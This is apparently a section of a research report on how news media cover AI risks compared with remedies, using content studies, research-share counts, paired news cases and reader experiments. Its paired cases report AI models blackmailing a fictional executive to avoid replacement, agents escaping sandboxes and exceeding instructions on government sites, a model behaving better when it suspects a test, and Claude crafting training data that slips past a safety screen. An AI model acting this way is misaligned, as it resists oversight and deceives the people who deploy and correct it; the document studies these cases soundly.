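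Risk (including false information, privacy and cheating) was the largest theme, at 21.6 per cent, followed by public debate at 15.0 per cent and the education technology industry at 13.4 per cent. The articles regularly mentioned opportunities, such as tutoring, but gave more attention to governance and safety than to teaching methods or teacher training. Basch and her colleagues concluded that the press had treated AI in schools mainly as a matter of policy and risk management.

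A school district's rule on chatbots, or a limit on what software may do with pupils' data, is a response to a risk, just as better teaching is. If such governance counts as a solution, the 542 articles may show that the press was quite interested in solutions, though more in rules than in teaching. The articles seem short of solutions only if the term is limited to better teaching.

### Whether regulation counts as mitigation

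The same ambiguity affects much larger counts, because regulation has been one of the main subjects of AI news. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse 293,729 articles that mainstream media worldwide published between January 2022 and July 2025. Regulation and ethics made up one of the five main topics. Of the 14 frames they searched for, "policy prescription and evaluation", which covers arguments for and about rules, and the economic frame were among the most common. The policy frame was especially prominent in media from European Union countries.

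Much of this coverage followed the European Union's AI Act. Reports on regulation appeared when the European Parliament agreed its negotiating position in spring 2023, when negotiators reached a deal that December, and when the Parliament adopted the law in March 2024. This timing fits the prediction of news-values theory that mitigation stories will cluster around votes and signings. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers analysed frames mainly in months with heavy coverage and so learned little about the quieter months between.

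*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a more recent report for the media-monitoring company Carma, also found a large amount of coverage about rules. It analysed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in the first half of 2026. The most common narrative was that AI raises productivity, and the second was "AI needs guardrails". But the guardrails narrative combined calls for regulation with worries about deepfakes, cyberattacks and privacy, so it could include both an article about a wave of faked videos and one about a law against them. The third, "AI as a trusted partner", included companies' assurances about security and governance, which may describe real safeguards or may only be advertising.

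An earlier topic analysis, which *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes, likewise put regulation and security into one topic and found that such articles tended to be neutral or negative. Researchers have in fact placed regulation on every side of the ledger:

| Study | Where regulation went |
|---|---|
| Ouchchy and colleagues | Among both the ethical issues and the recommendations |
| Allaham and colleagues | Among the risks, when rules were missing or inadequate |
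| Basch and colleagues | With risk management, in contrast to solutions in teaching |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | In a topic and a frame of its own |
| Sanchis | With the dangers that prompted calls for it |

The share of AI news that deals with mitigation depends on which articles about regulation count. Suppose that of 100 AI articles, three report a technical safeguard or a company rule and 20 concern regulation. Of those 20, four report a law that a legislature has passed, six describe a bill, seven demand rules or complain that there are none, and three report a government's decision to relax its rules. Mitigation's share is 3% if none of the 20 count and 23% if all of them do.

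| What the coder accepts as mitigation | Articles out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Technical safeguards and company rules only | 3 |
| Also laws passed | 7 |
| Also bills | 13 |
| Also demands for rules | 20 |
| Everything about regulation | 23 |

The largest total is almost eight times the smallest, even though the articles are the same. The largest is clearly too high, because an article can concern regulation without reporting any reduction in risk. For example, Sanchis describes a proposal in Argentina for an AI-friendly regulatory environment that would attract investment. The smallest is too low, because a law that forces companies to test their products can reduce risk as much as a technical fix can.

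A passed law counts as mitigation, but a demand for one does not, because the work has not started. Bills are harder to classify. Drafting one is work, but most bills in most legislatures never become law, and an article about a dispute between two parties may not mention what the bill would do. Researchers can avoid this decision by recording passed laws, bills, demands and relaxed rules separately, then publishing totals with and without each.

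### How well articles explain a risk

A reader who doesn't know how a danger arises cannot easily judge whether a proposed safeguard would stop it. If an article says only that a hospital's software may be "biased", the reader can't tell whether better data, a human check or a ban would help. In her master's project at Victoria University of Wellington, *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, Hannah Betts measured explanations of how dangers arise.

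Betts analysed 246 New Zealand news articles about AI from 2025, including some from the *New Zealand Herald*, Radio New Zealand, Stuff and two Māori news organisations. She sorted the risks using the same MIT catalogue as Allaham and his colleagues, and added four, including one concerning Māori control over Māori data. She also separated references that affirmed a risk from those that denied it or played it down, which simple counts of mentions do not do.

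More articles mentioned benefits than risks, most mentioned both, and the tone was more often positive than not. Governance failures and job losses came up often, while some other risks hardly appeared. Journalists connected only some benefits to the related risks. For example, they often discussed misuse alongside the ways AI empowers users, but rarely linked personalised services to manipulation.

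Betts then graded each reference to a risk by how much it explained:

| Depth | What the reader gets | Share of risk references |
|---|---|---|
| Informatory | The risk is named, with no definition or explanation | 42.6% |
| Elucidating | A definition, but not how or why the risk arises | 28.7% |
| Quasi-scientific | An account of the mechanism | 28.7% |

More than seven in ten references left out the mechanism. Because this figure counts references rather than articles, it may include cases where an article names a risk in its opening and explains it further down. Articles also don't need to explain every risk at length. A story about a stolen password, for example, can leave out how cryptography works. Betts did not grade explanations of remedies, but her scale could be used to distinguish an article that says a company has "added safeguards" from one that describes what they block.

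To find out why coverage looked like this, Betts interviewed eight journalists who had reported on high-risk uses of AI. She took "high-risk" from the European Union's AI Act and added uses that affected national sovereignty or Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Most of them came to AI through another beat, such as politics or health, and treated it like their other subjects.

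Their first theme was simplicity. They condensed technical material, kept to the big issues and explained mechanisms only when a story required it. On this account, the 42.6 per cent results largely from a rule that serves readers well on most subjects.

Access to sources also limited the journalists' reporting. Academics gave them angles and context, sometimes prompted stories, and in some cases pointed out the important risks. Government agencies and companies were less forthcoming. Reporters had to file official information requests to get data on the government's use of AI, and private companies had no duty to disclose anything.

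The journalists also saw themselves as generalists who rely on experts, and some thought a reporter could know enough to cover AI without understanding it in depth. Yet those who knew more recognised more risks and raised matters that their sources had left out. A company can choose not to mention a risk, so an article may omit it because nobody in the conversation brought it up. A reporter could miss a safeguard in the same way.

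Distrust of sources did not always stop the journalists from reporting weak evidence. One reported a test of a government model, later learned that the sample was very small, and was "not very proud of the story". Another printed an accuracy figure that sounded impressive but was not the measure specialists use. A third reported a company's claim of 92 per cent accuracy with "no reason not to believe them". This matters for mitigation because the evidence for a safeguard is also often a percentage that its maker supplies and a reporter on a deadline cannot check. Betts argues for legal transparency requirements and cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as a workable model.

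### A common reference for reporters

Climate reporters can look up what scientists agree on in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Betts argues that AI reporters have no equivalent, so what a journalist doesn't know gets left out of public discussion. The closest candidate is the International AI Safety Report (2026), but none of her eight interviewees mentioned it. It also covers only general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, so it is little help to reporters covering police facial recognition or bank credit scoring.

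The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025) is little known, but it covers technical safeguards and risk management. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advise on it without endorsing any policy. A reporter looking for an independent account of AI remedies could start with the update.

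Interviews with eight people in one small country cannot show how journalists elsewhere work, and the interviewees may have heard of documents they didn't mention. Climate coverage also gives reason to doubt how much a common reference would increase reporting on remedies, since British and American media under-reported the climate panel's volume on mitigation. A reference can help a reporter who has already decided to write about safeguards, but editors still decide whether to run the story.

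### Which academics reporters quote

If reporters depend on academics to tell them about risks and remedies, their choice of academics matters. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, researchers searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets, up to September 2019, for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in each country.

Ten people received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70 per cent in the United States. More than half of the specialists in each country had never been mentioned. The 16 per cent of specialists with an industry affiliation got 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. There was no statistically significant link between a scholar's citations and mentions in the press.

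Convenience is part of the explanation. Journalists told the researchers that they return to people who speak well and answer quickly, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other articles or press releases, so one appearance leads to more. Company press offices also do more to promote their researchers than universities can. But technology companies hire prominent academics, so some of these people may have been famous before they had a corporate post.

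Industry researchers can be good guides to mitigation, since many safeguards exist only inside companies and the people who built them know them best. But they have a stake in how well the safeguards appear to work, and readers may take a professor's title as a sign of independence. The sample also consists of specialists in machine learning and related fields, so it would have missed most lawyers and political scientists, who are more likely to be quoted on new laws than on neural networks.

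The figures predate ChatGPT, and the mix of people commenting on AI has changed since. In Carma's 2026 data, Sanchis found that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators on AI, although the public ranked them among the least trusted sources and academics as the most trusted. She also found that media coverage presented governments as most responsible for the future of AI, while the public held the companies that develop and deploy it most responsible. Readers who want to know what a developer has done about a danger may therefore find an article about what the government should do instead.

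### The safety share of AI research

The most common measure of how much mitigation work the news could cover is the share of AI research that concerns safety. In 2024 Semafor reported that the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had counted that share at 2 per cent. Among papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 the share was 5 per cent, and for China it was 1 per cent.

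An update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number had grown by 312 per cent, but AI research as a whole had grown too, so the share was still about 2 per cent. The observatory used a machine-learning model to apply a very broad definition of safety, and warned that the results were estimates. It left out articles published only in Chinese and unpublished company research.

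The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers fewer papers, all from leading conferences. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of papers (34) in 2020 to 6.4 per cent (1,282) in 2025, with most of the growth after 2023. Papers on AI ethics, which covered harms to people and groups such as discrimination and loss of privacy, made up another 6.0 per cent in 2025.

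On samples of the same papers, a second model's results matched the first screening 98 per cent of the time. The two models' results differed more on whether safety was central to a paper or only a side note, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the trend does not depend on them.

| Count | Literature | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles worldwide, 2018–2023 | Very broad | About 2% |
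| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020 | Safety of highly capable systems | 0.5% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Safety of highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | The same, plus AI ethics | 12.4% |

The narrower definition gives the higher share in 2025 because the two figures cover different literature and dates. Many AI articles apply existing methods in fields such as medicine or engineering, and few of those appear at these conferences. The 2 per cent figure describes AI research in general up to 2023 and does not apply to today's leading conferences.

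Silva's main argument is that AI safety, a field that claims to protect humanity, has defined itself in a way that excludes harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, although some showed that toxicity filters, a safety measure, penalise speakers of African American English. News stories about AI threats regularly cover discrimination, so repairing a biased system counts as mitigation, and leaving ethics papers out of the baseline would halve the 2025 figure.

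Only some safety research deals with mitigation. Silva put 422 of the safety papers under red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and a newspaper that covered one would probably write a threat story. Another 761 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which may help with safety later. Alignment training and safeguards, the two categories that most plainly aim to change or restrain what a model does, had 522 papers, or 24 per cent of the safety papers and less than 1 per cent of the whole collection. Research on controlling AI systems, detecting scheming, and testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risks together accounted for only 28 papers in six years.

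Laws, company rules and internal testing also rarely appear in academic proceedings. The research share therefore measures only one kind of mitigation effort, and its main advantage is that a count is available.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have directly compared how much the press covers AI mitigation with how much mitigation work is done. Recommendations appeared in 82 per cent of the articles that Ouchchy and her colleagues studied, and safety accounts for about 2 per cent of AI research. These figures are not evidence that the press over-reports remedies by a factor of 40, because the first measures advice in articles about ethics and the second counts papers.

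According to Middle East AI News, Carma's 2025 study found that the public prioritised safety, preventing misuse and cybersecurity, and that news coverage under-emphasised all three. This suggests that people want more coverage of these topics, but those who say in a survey that safety matters may still not read articles about it.

As a first test, researchers could do what Perga and her colleagues did for climate papers and search the news for each of the 422 red-teaming papers and 522 papers on alignment training and safeguards that Silva has classified. If newsrooms ignored the difference between finding a weakness and repairing one, similar proportions of the two groups should get coverage, once the researchers adjusted for the year, the authors' employers and whether anyone issued a press release. Few conference papers reach newspapers, so the numbers would be small, and the test would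 not measure coverage of laws.

A fuller design would work from events:

1. Researchers list a year's AI developments from sources outside the news, such as conference proceedings, company safety reports, regulators' decisions and court records. They label each one as a capability, a danger or a remedy.
2. Experts rate the importance of each event without knowing how much coverage it received. Ratings should include the harm that a remedy is likely to avert.
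3. The researchers choose events of similar importance from each group and note whether the source publicised them.
4. They search a fixed set of newspapers, broadcasters and specialist publications for reports within, say, 30 days.
5. Coders record each article's main news, any remedy it mentions lower down, how well it explains that remedy and whether it gives evidence that the remedy works. Laws, bills, demands and relaxed rules get separate codes.
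6. The researchers compare the proportion of each group that became news.

Suppose reporters covered 60 of 300 dangers and 15 of 300 remedies. They would have reported 20 per cent of the dangers and 5 per cent of the remedies, a ratio of four, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2.3 to 6.9. A ratio near one would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that newsrooms neglect mitigation. If the ratio were four overall but close to one among events with a press release, the shortage of mitigation news would begin with the sources, and better publicity for safeguards might reduce it. If the ratio were also four among those events, editors or their readers would more likely be the cause.

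The importance ratings would be the weakest part of this design. Experts can disagree widely about how much harm a safeguard averts, and a panel of people who work on AI safety might rate remedies higher than a panel of engineers who build products. Researchers could run the comparison with each panel's ratings and report both results. The list of remedies would also be incomplete, because companies do not announce every filter they install, while some dangers become public even when companies would prefer to keep them private.

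## Paired cases of a problem and its remedy in the press

Until researchers run such a comparison, the nearest substitute is to pick a danger, find the work that addressed it, and see how the press reported each. The company and the subject stay the same, so a difference in coverage is less likely to come from one topic being more interesting. Pairs also show where in an article the remedy appears.

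Paired cases cannot show how often newsrooms neglect remedies, because the result depends on how the pairs are chosen. A researcher who starts from a danger will usually pick a famous one, which is famous because it had unusually heavy coverage, and almost any remedy would look neglected beside it. Starting from a well-known remedy would probably give the opposite result. Cases are more useful for learning how a remedy gets into the news, or fails to, and for checking whether a simple count is reliable.

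### Blackmail in a test, and the retraining that reduced it

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a long safety document, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It described a simulation in which the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. In June, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described a larger experiment with 16 models from several developers.

The researchers gave each model the role of Alex, an assistant that could read and send a fictional company's email, and told it to promote American interests. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. The researchers closed off the alternatives, for example by having the emails imply that the chief executive was unreachable and that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's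 mind.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, they did not misbehave. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Almost a year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 8 May 2026) traced the behaviour to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. For Claude 4, that training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training on general text, which probably included many science-fiction stories about dangerous machines.

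The obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in similar situations, cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Examples of an AI advising a person who faced a dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and they also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of tests.

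The work produced several before-and-after figures, which measure different things:

| Fall in misbehaviour | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 96% to 0% | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4, compared with blackmail by Claude models since Haiku 4.5 |
| 65% to 19% | Blackmail before and after training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs |
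| 22% to 3% | An average of three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) for Claude Sonnet 4, before and after training on reasoned refusals |

The remedy matches the problem only in part. The blackmail test is the same, but nine of the 16 models tested in 2025 came from other companies, and Anthropic retrained only its own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that the blackmail rate fell from 96 per cent to zero. That fall is limited evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models.

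An editor would have had good reason to reject a headline saying that Anthropic had solved AI blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

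### How the press reported the blackmail and the retraining

In early December 2026, a web search for "Anthropic Claude blackmail news May 2025" returned 19 results, four of which were reports by large outlets. Three appeared on 23 May 2025: Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), and *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025). *Fortune* published the fourth, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), on 23 June, after the fuller study. All four headlines were about the misbehaviour.

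The same search with "May 2026" also returned 19 results, but none was a large outlet's report on the remedy. The search had missed such reports, so the four-to-nil result is weaker support than it appears for the hypothesis that newsrooms neglect mitigation. Leistner (2026) covered the remedy for Euronews on 11 May in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, and the headline contains the words "Anthropic", "Claude" and "blackmail".

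The news aggregator Ground News, which groups articles about the same event, had also collected reports on it. One group, *Anthropic says 'evil' portrayals of AI were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, listed 12 articles, the earliest from the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 10 May. Another, *Anthropic Says Internet Posts About 'Evil AI' Behind Claude's Blackmail Threats*, listed seven. The two groups may overlap, so their total could count some articles twice, and they cannot be compared with the four reports from 2025, which came from a different kind of search. The four-to-nil result may reflect how a search engine ranks pages more than what newsrooms published.

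The content of the articles is better evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic had no remedy for the blackmail, so reporters had none to describe. Some articles mentioned safeguards, but for other problems. Axios reported that Anthropic had added safety measures because it rated Opus 4 at Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, a rating that mainly concerned help with nuclear and biological weapons. The summary of the first *Fortune* article mentioned a fix for a different fault. A hurried reader could have concluded that Anthropic had already dealt with the blackmail. Nolan's June article included the caveat that the tests had forced the models to choose between harm and failure.

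The press also selected from within the system card, which Axios reported was 120 pages long. Anthropic later remarked that one detail in it, the blackmail, had received widespread attention.

The headlines of May 2026 mostly reported the cause of the behaviour, not the repair. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) first mentioned the attempts to correct the model in its second paragraph. Kutasov and colleagues attributed the behaviour to both science fiction in the training text and a gap in Anthropic's own safety training. The headlines used the science fiction, which is more surprising and makes the company look less to blame. A reader who saw only the headline might think the remedy was to stop writing stories about evil AI.

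Some reports gave the remedy more prominence. One headline in the smaller Ground News group read that Claude "Won't Blackmail You Anymore". The Next Web (2026) put the remedy in its subheading and explained the method, but presented it as a reason for unease that should make people "stop and think". As news-values theory predicts, the remedy became newsworthy through other news values, here surprise, blame and a link to a famous story.

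Reporters were still drawn to that story a year after the test. On 8 May 2026, the day the paper appeared, PCWorld's *Why is Claude always blackmailing people?* (2026) called the blackmail scenario "catnip for tech reporters" and the truth "boring".

The scenario's appeal was partly deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted the exercise to give them something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The remedy appeared in a technical post about training data. The difference in vividness therefore began with the source, as much of the exaggeration in health news does, and the pair compares two styles of publication as well as two kinds of news. But the technical post also had material for a vivid story, because its appendix shows an untrained model reasoning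 about how to use the affair and a retrained model arguing that people should shut down any AI that blackmails its operators.

### OpenAI's pause and the safeguards that followed

OpenAI's September 2026 pause is harder to divide into a problem and a remedy, because pausing is itself a way to reduce risk. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The document also describes how OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour when staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse after release.

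The first reports gave different reasons for the pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (*Fortune*, 26 September), linked it to agents that had escaped a sandbox the previous weekend. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Associated Press, the same day), linked it to incidents over the summer, when agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. The explanation affects how a reader would judge the safeguards. Training models without internet access directly addresses a sandbox escape, but it less obviously addresses agents that misuse access they already have.

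Condon mentioned a remedy in the fourth paragraph, reporting OpenAI's promise to resume training only when it was confident it had "additional safeguards". OpenAI gave details two days later in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which set out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said it was still working towards such documents.

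A news search for "OpenAI pauses training after model gained internet access" returned ten results, eight of them about the September pause. A search on the November document returned nine results, only one of them about the document. The counts can't be fairly compared because the searches used different words and the first named the pause directly. Most of the eight reports were also partly about a remedy, since the pause was itself a remedy.

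The only report on the November document was in Japanese. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) appeared on a news site on 22 November. Its headline covered only mitigation, listing safeguards in three stages, training cut off from the internet, and a halt within 35 seconds. The article explained that OpenAI automatically stops a training job if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

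By 18 November, English-language outlets had already reported much of the remedy, including its most striking safeguard. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in TIME that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Almost four weeks before the November document, the Engadget article *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) put the safeguard in its headline. A researcher who searched only for coverage of the document would wrongly conclude that the press had ignored the safeguard.

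The sequence from August to November fits news-values theory fairly well. The slowdown made headlines because companies rarely hold back their own products. The September story was partly about a failed remedy, because Kahn reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after an earlier attack on the AI company Hugging Face had proved insufficient. The October story was about a single measure that could fit in a headline. The November document was more detailed but contained little new information. Based on the searches, it seems to have received the least attention.

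Other events may have increased the September coverage. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about human extinction. Condon also noted that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had just discussed the dangers of AI. Editors already had reasons to run stories about AI that month, and a remedy announced then might have received more coverage than one announced in November.

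### Problems usually come first

The paper on the blackmail remedy appeared 50 weeks after the first reports of the blackmail. Such a delay is normal, because researchers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and publishing the fault lets others work on it. Anthropic said it tested its models this way to get early warning and to help develop mitigations. Companies sometimes wait for repairs, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview so that partners could fix their software first.

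The delay between a problem and its remedy can make threat stories outnumber mitigation stories even if editors have no preference. Suppose researchers find a remedy for every problem exactly one year after reporting it, newsrooms cover every problem and every remedy, and the number of new problems doubles each year. In a year with 40 new problems, the remedies will be for the previous year's 20, so readers will see two threat stories for every mitigation story. The OECD's incident count grew by an average of 52 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, and if problems grew at that rate, the ratio would be about 1.5. Remedies often take longer than a year or never arrive, which would raise the ratio.

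A comparison of coverage should therefore measure coverage of the problem and of the remedy from the date each one's own document was published, and should include only problems that have a published remedy. A study that included other problems would count the lack of a remedy as a lack of coverage.

Two Anthropic papers from 2026 came out in the opposite order, with the remedy first. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al.) reported that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In October, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al.) reported a stress test in which researchers told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen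 and still make a small model misbehave. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

These papers are a poor match as problem and remedy, because the August methods reduced known failures that researchers could already measure, while the October paper concerned harmful data that a screen does not catch. They are still useful for comparing editors' choices, because both came from the same company within about two months, used AI to do alignment research, and tested small models. The good news came first, so the usual delay cannot explain any preference for the October paper. News-values theory predicts more coverage for the October paper, which involves deception and a defeated safeguard, than for the August paper, which reports ten modest improvements. Fiction, which helped to repair Claude in the blackmail work, helped to corrupt another model in the October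 paper.

### When the safeguard makes the headline

A safeguard can make the headline when it comes with a new product. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from whose training data it had removed material on cyberattacks. The Next Web's headline that month was *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The release gave reporters a dated event to cover, and a company deliberately making its product worse at something is unusual enough to be news.

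The headline was accurate, but it could mislead a reader about the level of risk. Removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so even with the safeguard the new model was much better at hacking than the old one. An editor could have written an equally accurate headline about capability, reporting that Moonshot's new model had more than doubled the old one's score. The case is evidence against the claim that mitigation never leads the news, but it also shows that a mitigation headline does not necessarily mean the danger has fallen.

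November reports on Claude Mythos 5.2 described both improvements and concerns. Like Kovacs's headline, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) paired a capability gain with a safety gain. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But the article also reported that the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thought this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

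In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better because it detects tests, the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent overstates the gain. Help Net Security reported both the fall and the suspicion that the model detects tests, and readers needed both to judge the safeguard. With only one of them, the article would have been either a mitigation story or a threat story.

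Both outlets cover computer security, so their readers include many people who choose or defend software for a living. These readers can use details about how well a model stays inside its sandbox, which a general newspaper might have left out.

### One group's findings in the press

The stories in a research group's list of press coverage share a source, so only the choice of findings is left to compare. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Its *In the press* describes its subjects as scheming, loss of control and monitoring. The table below lists the six most recent entries, all from October 2026. The last column classifies them by headline alone.

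| Date | Subject of the headline | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | "The Myth of Safe AI" | Threat |
| 16 October | Agents "going rogue", partly because of AI companies' training choices | Threat |
| 15 October | Fears that a Chinese model can fake safety tests | Threat |
| 11 October | The people who test AI for safety "stepping into the spotlight" | Mitigation |
| 7 October | Sabotage, lying and manipulation by a chatbot | Threat |
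| 6 October | What makes a good safety test, and why the best may fall short | Mixed |

Four of the six headlines are threat stories, and none is about a safeguard that worked. Apollo files all six under "Scheming & Evaluations", a field that looks for bad behaviour, so its results would produce threat stories even if reporters chose among them at random. None is filed under Monitoring, the closest to a remedy on Apollo's list of subjects. Six headlines from one month are too few to show a pattern, and they leave out the findings that reporters passed over.

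*Media & writing*, a list kept by AE Studio, a company with an alignment research team, is more mixed. Two entries from November 2026 are threat stories, in which *The Register* and *TechRadar* reported an experiment where coding agents shared secret tokens after other agents offered to help them. But in August, *Forbes* covered GRAM, a method AE Studio developed with Anthropic that confines dangerous knowledge to modules developers can switch on or off. *Fortune* had devoted several paragraphs to GRAM in July, in an article about how the logistics company C.H. Robinson uses AI.

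Both kinds of finding from AE Studio reached well-known outlets, which is evidence against a complete block on mitigation news, but the coverage differed. The secret-sharing experiment was the main news in two technology publications, while the safeguard received one explanatory article by the Forbes writer Lance Eliot and a secondary mention in *Fortune*. A count of headlines would have missed the *Fortune* passage. AE Studio also chooses what goes on its list, and because it sells its expertise, it has a reason to include every favourable mention of a method it helped invent.

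## Experiments on how coverage changes readers' views

Article counts and paired cases can describe what newsrooms publish, but not how it affects readers. Someone who reads a lot about AI disasters and worries about them may have worried first and then looked for the articles. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read, so that on average the groups differ only in their reading.

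### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that stories about existential risk draw attention away from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

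Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five headlines, each with its opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. The groups saw different stories, rather than one story told in different ways, so the experiment is closer to a test of news selection than most framing experiments are.

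The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The June study also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group.

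| Rating of immediate risks | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 in February was significant. This is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because people who had read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms too. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June study. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

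Ratings have a limitation here, because a participant can raise one without lowering another, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time and an editor has limited space at the top of a home page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether existential risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

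The experiment compared two kinds of threat story with good news about AI. None of the headline groups read about a safeguard, so the experiment did not test the effect of leaving mitigation out.

### Good news and bad news about AI

A longer text can move opinion further than five headlines. In an American survey in May 2024, one group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read 405 words on how AI would harm those same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

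| Outcome (1–7) | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all possible problems first | No clear change | +0.31 |

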